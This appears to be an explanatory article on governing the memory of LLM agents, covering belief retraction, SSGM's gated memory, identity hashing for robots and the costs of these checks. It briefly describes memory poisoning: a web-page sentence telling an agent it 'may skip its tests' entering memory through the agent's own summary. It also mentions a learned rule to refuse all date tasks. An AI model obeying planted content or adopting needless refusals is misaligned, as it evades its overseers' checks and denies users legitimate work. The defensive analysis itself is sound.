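Suppose an agent believes that a library is sound, takes this as evidence that the date errors are its own, and therefore decides to ask the user to check every date. If the library turns out to be broken, PACMI would mark the belief about the library as superseded, the belief about the errors as needing verification, and the decision as historical.

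PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Overwriting old memories reduced accuracy on questions about the past to 42%. Errors rose from 3 to 11 without the step that traces dependencies, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and the researchers supplied the links between them, which a real agent would have to work out itself.

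An agent can withdraw a belief without asserting the opposite. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes the classical distinction between revision, which adds new information, and contraction, which only removes a belief. An agent that learns the library caused two failures has a reason to stop believing "I mishandle dates", but not yet a reason to believe "I convert dates reliably".

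### SSGM, gate by gate

In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) combine several safeguards in a design called Stability and Safety Governed Memory (SSGM). The agent can't read or write its memory directly, because a separate layer of software controls both.

The write gate compares each proposed update, ΔM, with a protected set of core facts:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ ∪ G(ΔM, core facts)

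The gate G returns an update if it is consistent with the core facts and returns nothing if it contradicts them. This protects settled facts, but "I mishandle dates" would pass unless a core fact contradicted it. If the core facts included "I convert dates reliably", the gate would also block a true report that the agent had become worse at dates. As written, the formula also rejects a whole batch of updates if one of them contradicts a core fact.

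The read gate applies three tests to memories that match a query. It checks whether a trusted source created the memory, whether the current user or agent may see it, and whether it is fresh enough. Freshness follows a Weibull curve:

w = exp(−(t / η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the memory's last successful retrieval, η sets how quickly memories age, and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η at 30 days and κ at 2, a memory's freshness is 0.78 after 15 days and 0.02 after 60. Because each successful retrieval resets t, a false self-statement that the agent retrieves every day would stay fresh.

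SSGM also keeps an editable memory and a log that the agent can only add to. A periodic reconciliation step compares the memory with the log and corrects the memory. Lam and colleagues prove that if each update adds an error of at most ε, reconciling every N updates limits the accumulated error to about N × ε, plus whatever error the reconciliation leaves. With an ε of 0.001, the limit after 1,000 updates would be 1.0 without reconciliation, and 0.05 plus the remainder with reconciliation every 50 updates. The proof assumes that this remainder stays small, but if the log doesn't record causes, a model could reach the same wrong conclusion each time it rereads the log.

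The design by Lam and colleagues is least complete in its treatment of untrusted content. They list a write filter against planted instructions, but their formula for the write gate only checks for contradictions. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "This agent may skip its tests". If an attacker wrote that sentence directly into the agent's memory, the read gate's test of origin should stop it. But if the agent read the page and saved its own summary, the memory would presumably carry the agent's valid signature. The program would need to record where the content came from as well as who wrote the memory.

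Ding and colleagues recommend that every record carry information such as who authorized it, where it applies, and which sources and rewrites produced it. They also recommend quarantining new records until they pass validation. Few systems come close to this. Of the 435 works they coded, 87 dealt with validation and 27 offered any rollback. SSGM is still a proposed design, and Lam and colleagues present its expected benefits as three hypotheses for others to test.

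### Consolidation without identity drift

*Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a practical problem. If a hospital has certified a particular robot, an auditor needs to know that it is still the same one after months of learning.

One design keeps what a robot learns out of the certificate that identifies it. A manifest with seven fields defines the robot's identity, and a program computes a hash from it that changes if the manifest does. Ordinary code, not a language model, counts outcomes in the event log and writes the results to a separate table. In one example, the robot learns to grip glass cups with a force of 25 newtons, and the table includes a confidence value, the number of observations and a pointer to the latest supporting event. The robot's planner can read the table but can't edit it.

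The program doesn't read the table when it computes the hash, so the hash stays the same whatever the table contains, even "Refuse every task involving dates". The method defines identity so that learned behavior doesn't count, and it doesn't prevent that behavior from changing. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the robot "operationally changed" and expect it to behave differently in week 52 than in week 1.

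An auditor can still use the definition to confirm that the manifest hasn't changed and that the robot's actions still pass through the same safety checks. But the hash can't show that the robot is as cautious as before. Qin and colleagues write that learned facts must not become a hidden way to change how much risk the robot accepts, but they leave that problem to separate work.

Counting also prevents some false self-descriptions, because the table could record that two conversions with a certain library failed but not a judgment such as "I am careless". Qin and colleagues postpone facts written by a language model until human review and other safeguards are in place.

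The main test simulated a robot that had succeeded in 80% of its past grasps of glass cups and 20% of its past grasps of unknown objects. The robot attempted a grasp only if its confidence was at least 0.5. Over 1,000 decisions, unproductive attempts fell from about 498 to 110 on average. Marking every known skill as fully reliable gave no improvement, so the benefit came from the confidence values.

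The robot achieved this by no longer trying to grasp unknown objects. Successful grasps also fell, from about 503 to 435, counting every attempt that wasn't unproductive as a success. Because the system's confidence doesn't fade with age, a robot that got better at handling unknown objects might never detect the improvement.

### The six-entry log in a guarded loop

The following loop combines these proposals to show how they might work together. It is an illustration, not a tested system.

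The program records the expected date, the returned date and the library for every conversion. At the end of the session, a model that didn't do the work reads all six entries and answers the question "What caused each result, and which entries show it?" It is allowed to propose no statement. If it proposes one, the program confirms that the cited entries exist, and another model checks whether they establish the whole statement. The program loads accepted statements only for relevant tasks.

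| Proposed statement | Entries cited | First decision | Later decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I mishandle dates" | 1, 2, 3 | Held back, because the cause is unknown | Rejected |
| "My date conversions can come out a day early" | 1, 2 | Stored with low confidence for 30 days | Withdrawn |
| "I once swapped day and month" | 3 | Stored as a single event | Kept |
| "I am good at refactoring" | 4 | Held back until there are more examples | Still held back |
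| "I work fast" | 4, 5 | Rejected, because one remark about one job isn't enough | No change |
| "I leave work unfinished" | 6 | Held back, because the cause is unknown | Replaced with "My sessions end after an hour" |

The agent also commits to asking the user to confirm every date, and the program links that commitment to the stored statement about dates coming out a day early. The statement accurately describes the results, but it makes the agent more likely to look for the fault in its own work.

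A week later, the program tests the statement by having the agent convert ten known dates with the project's library and then with a different one. All ten are a day early with the project's library and correct with the other. The program records the fault as a fact about the library and withdraws the statement about the agent. It then follows the link to the commitment and marks it as needing verification. The agent replaces it with a narrower commitment to check the order of day and month. For entry 6, the program reads its own settings and finds the one-hour limit.

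The agent's estimated ability changes as well. Qin and colleagues' test included a cautious estimate that starts from even odds and gives them the weight of ten observations:

estimate = (successes + 5) / (attempts + 10)

With three failures in three attempts, the estimate is 5/13, or 0.38. A planner that required 0.5 would stop converting dates. Removing the two library failures raises the estimate to 5/11, or 0.45, which still isn't evidence of skill. Adding the ten correct conversions with the second library raises it to 15/21, or 0.71.

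The result depends on two earlier choices. If the log had contained only "wrong date", entry 3 would have looked the same as the first two. And if the program had run the test only with the project's library, the test would have produced ten more failures and strengthened the false belief.

### What the safeguards cost

The program has to store the original records for as long as any statement cites them. WikiTrace also puts every lesson in the prompt, so the prompt grows with the memory. WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as using the lessons alone.

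Checks add delay. In the shared-memory test, the median write took 1.8 seconds, and one in twenty took longer than about 4.9 seconds. PACMI made 400 extra model calls, while the methods with the next-highest totals made 100. Counting is faster, and Qin and colleagues' program processed 100,000 records in about 0.3 seconds. A program can also run its checks after the agent has replied to the user, but until they finish, the agent may act on a statement that will fail them.

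Human review is harder to speed up. If an agent proposes ten statements a night and each takes a minute to check, review takes 70 minutes a week. For fifty agents, it takes about 58 hours. Reviewers with that workload may start approving statements without opening the records. It would make sense to reserve their attention for identity files and commitments that affect many tasks.

Blocking true lessons also slows learning. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) measures the contamination rate, which is the share of stored memories that are false, separately from admission recall, which is the share of correct candidates that the gate admits. A gate that rejects nearly every candidate can have a very low contamination rate while the agent learns almost nothing.

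In Zhu and colleagues' results, about 80 of every 100 proposed lessons were correct. The unanimous vote blocked roughly 18 of the 20 wrong lessons but also 14 of the 80 correct ones. This trade-off is worthwhile unless the benefit of a correct lesson is more than about 1.2 times the harm of a wrong one.

The right balance also depends on what the lesson is about. An agent that needs three failures before it stores "this web service is unreliable" wastes a few calls, but the same rule would let it delete the customer database three times before it stored "this command deletes the customer database."
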